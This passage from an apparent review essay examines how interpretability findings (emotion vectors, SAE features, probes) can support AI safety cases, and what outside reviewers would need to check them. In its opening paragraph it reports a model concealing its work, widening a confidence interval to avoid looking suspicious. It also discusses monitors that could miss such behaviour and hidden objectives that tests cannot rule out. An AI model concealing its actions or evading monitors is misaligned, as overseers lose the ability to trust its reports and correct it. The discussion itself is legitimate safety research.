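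A second internal method is most useful when rival explanations predict different results. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) makes this point about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose system card appeared in April 2026. Anthropic had used "emotion vectors", directions derived from stories about 171 human emotions, to study some kinds of misbehaviour, but for two episodes of concealment it reported only SAE features and verbaliser descriptions. In one of these episodes, the model widened a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious.

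Peiris considers two explanations. Emotions such as desperation may help drive the misbehaviour, or the model may represent its situation, for example that someone is monitoring it, in a way that only partly overlaps with emotions. Applying the emotion vectors to the concealment episodes would help decide between these explanations. If the vectors are barely active while the SAE's concealment features are strongly active, a monitor based on emotions would miss this kind of behaviour. Reporting the results of both methods for every episode would also prevent a developer from showing only the cases where the methods agree.

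### What safety cases ask of interpretability

A developer can present its evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use. People disagree about how much of that argument interpretability can support.

On the more cautious view, interpretability should play a supporting role. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls it one component of a layered defence and says that whether understanding a model's mechanisms helps make it safer is largely untested. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, argues that findings about a model's internals can suggest tests of its safeguards but cannot certify its overall safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists mechanistic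 evidence as one of seven kinds of evidence, which also include expert judgement and data from real use. Similarly, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used "exploratory interpretability investigations" as one of several supports for the claim that its model could not undermine the alignment assessment.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper from May 2026, argues that results from test environments cannot by themselves support claims that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. It argues that such claims need evidence from inside the model that outside evaluators can reproduce, including probes, experiments that alter activations, and comparisons of the model before and after training. It also argues that restricting what a model can do is a useful supplement but cannot establish that a hidden objective is absent.

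This is a strong case against relying on behaviour alone, especially when models recognise tests. But internal evidence may not fill the gap, because the calculation about silence applies to a deception feature as well as to a behavioural test. The position paper acknowledges the danger of "fragile assurance" and calls its proposal a hypothesis to test.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it, along with how carefully they train it and whether developers will hold it back when something looks wrong. Lindsey, also at Anthropic, thinks monitors based on internal activity are not yet ready to be a primary line of defence. These views are compatible because interpretability can be essential in the long run and still be too weak for today's decisions.

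No regulator or AI security institute appears to have set a standard for how reliable a feature must be. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the lack of standardised evaluation a persistent problem and proposes tests of faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Such tests would make results easier to compare, but one pass mark for all decisions would make little sense.

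In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) want the people responsible for a decision to show that their argument is consistent, rests on evidence, fits with outside sources, and uses simplifications that are true enough for that decision. They expect more rigour for more serious decisions.

A feature's label is a simplification. Calling a feature "deception" when it also fires on thrillers and court cases may be true enough for choosing which transcripts to read, but not for concluding that a model is honest. Barrett and colleagues would also test whether decision-makers can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the argument. For example, someone relying on a deception feature not firing might have to predict which deceptive transcripts it would miss. The researchers tried their method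 on a fictional robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write its product code, but have not yet given the tests to any decision-makers.

Outside reviewers can also challenge the argument. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's models to be very low but not completely negligible, and Anthropic published reviews by its own staff and by METR alongside the report. To review a claim based on features in the same way, outsiders would need the SAE, the passages behind each label and the full list of features the developer considered. Otherwise they could not tell whether "fake or suspicious content" was a fair description of a feature or whether the investigators had overlooked a more worrying one.
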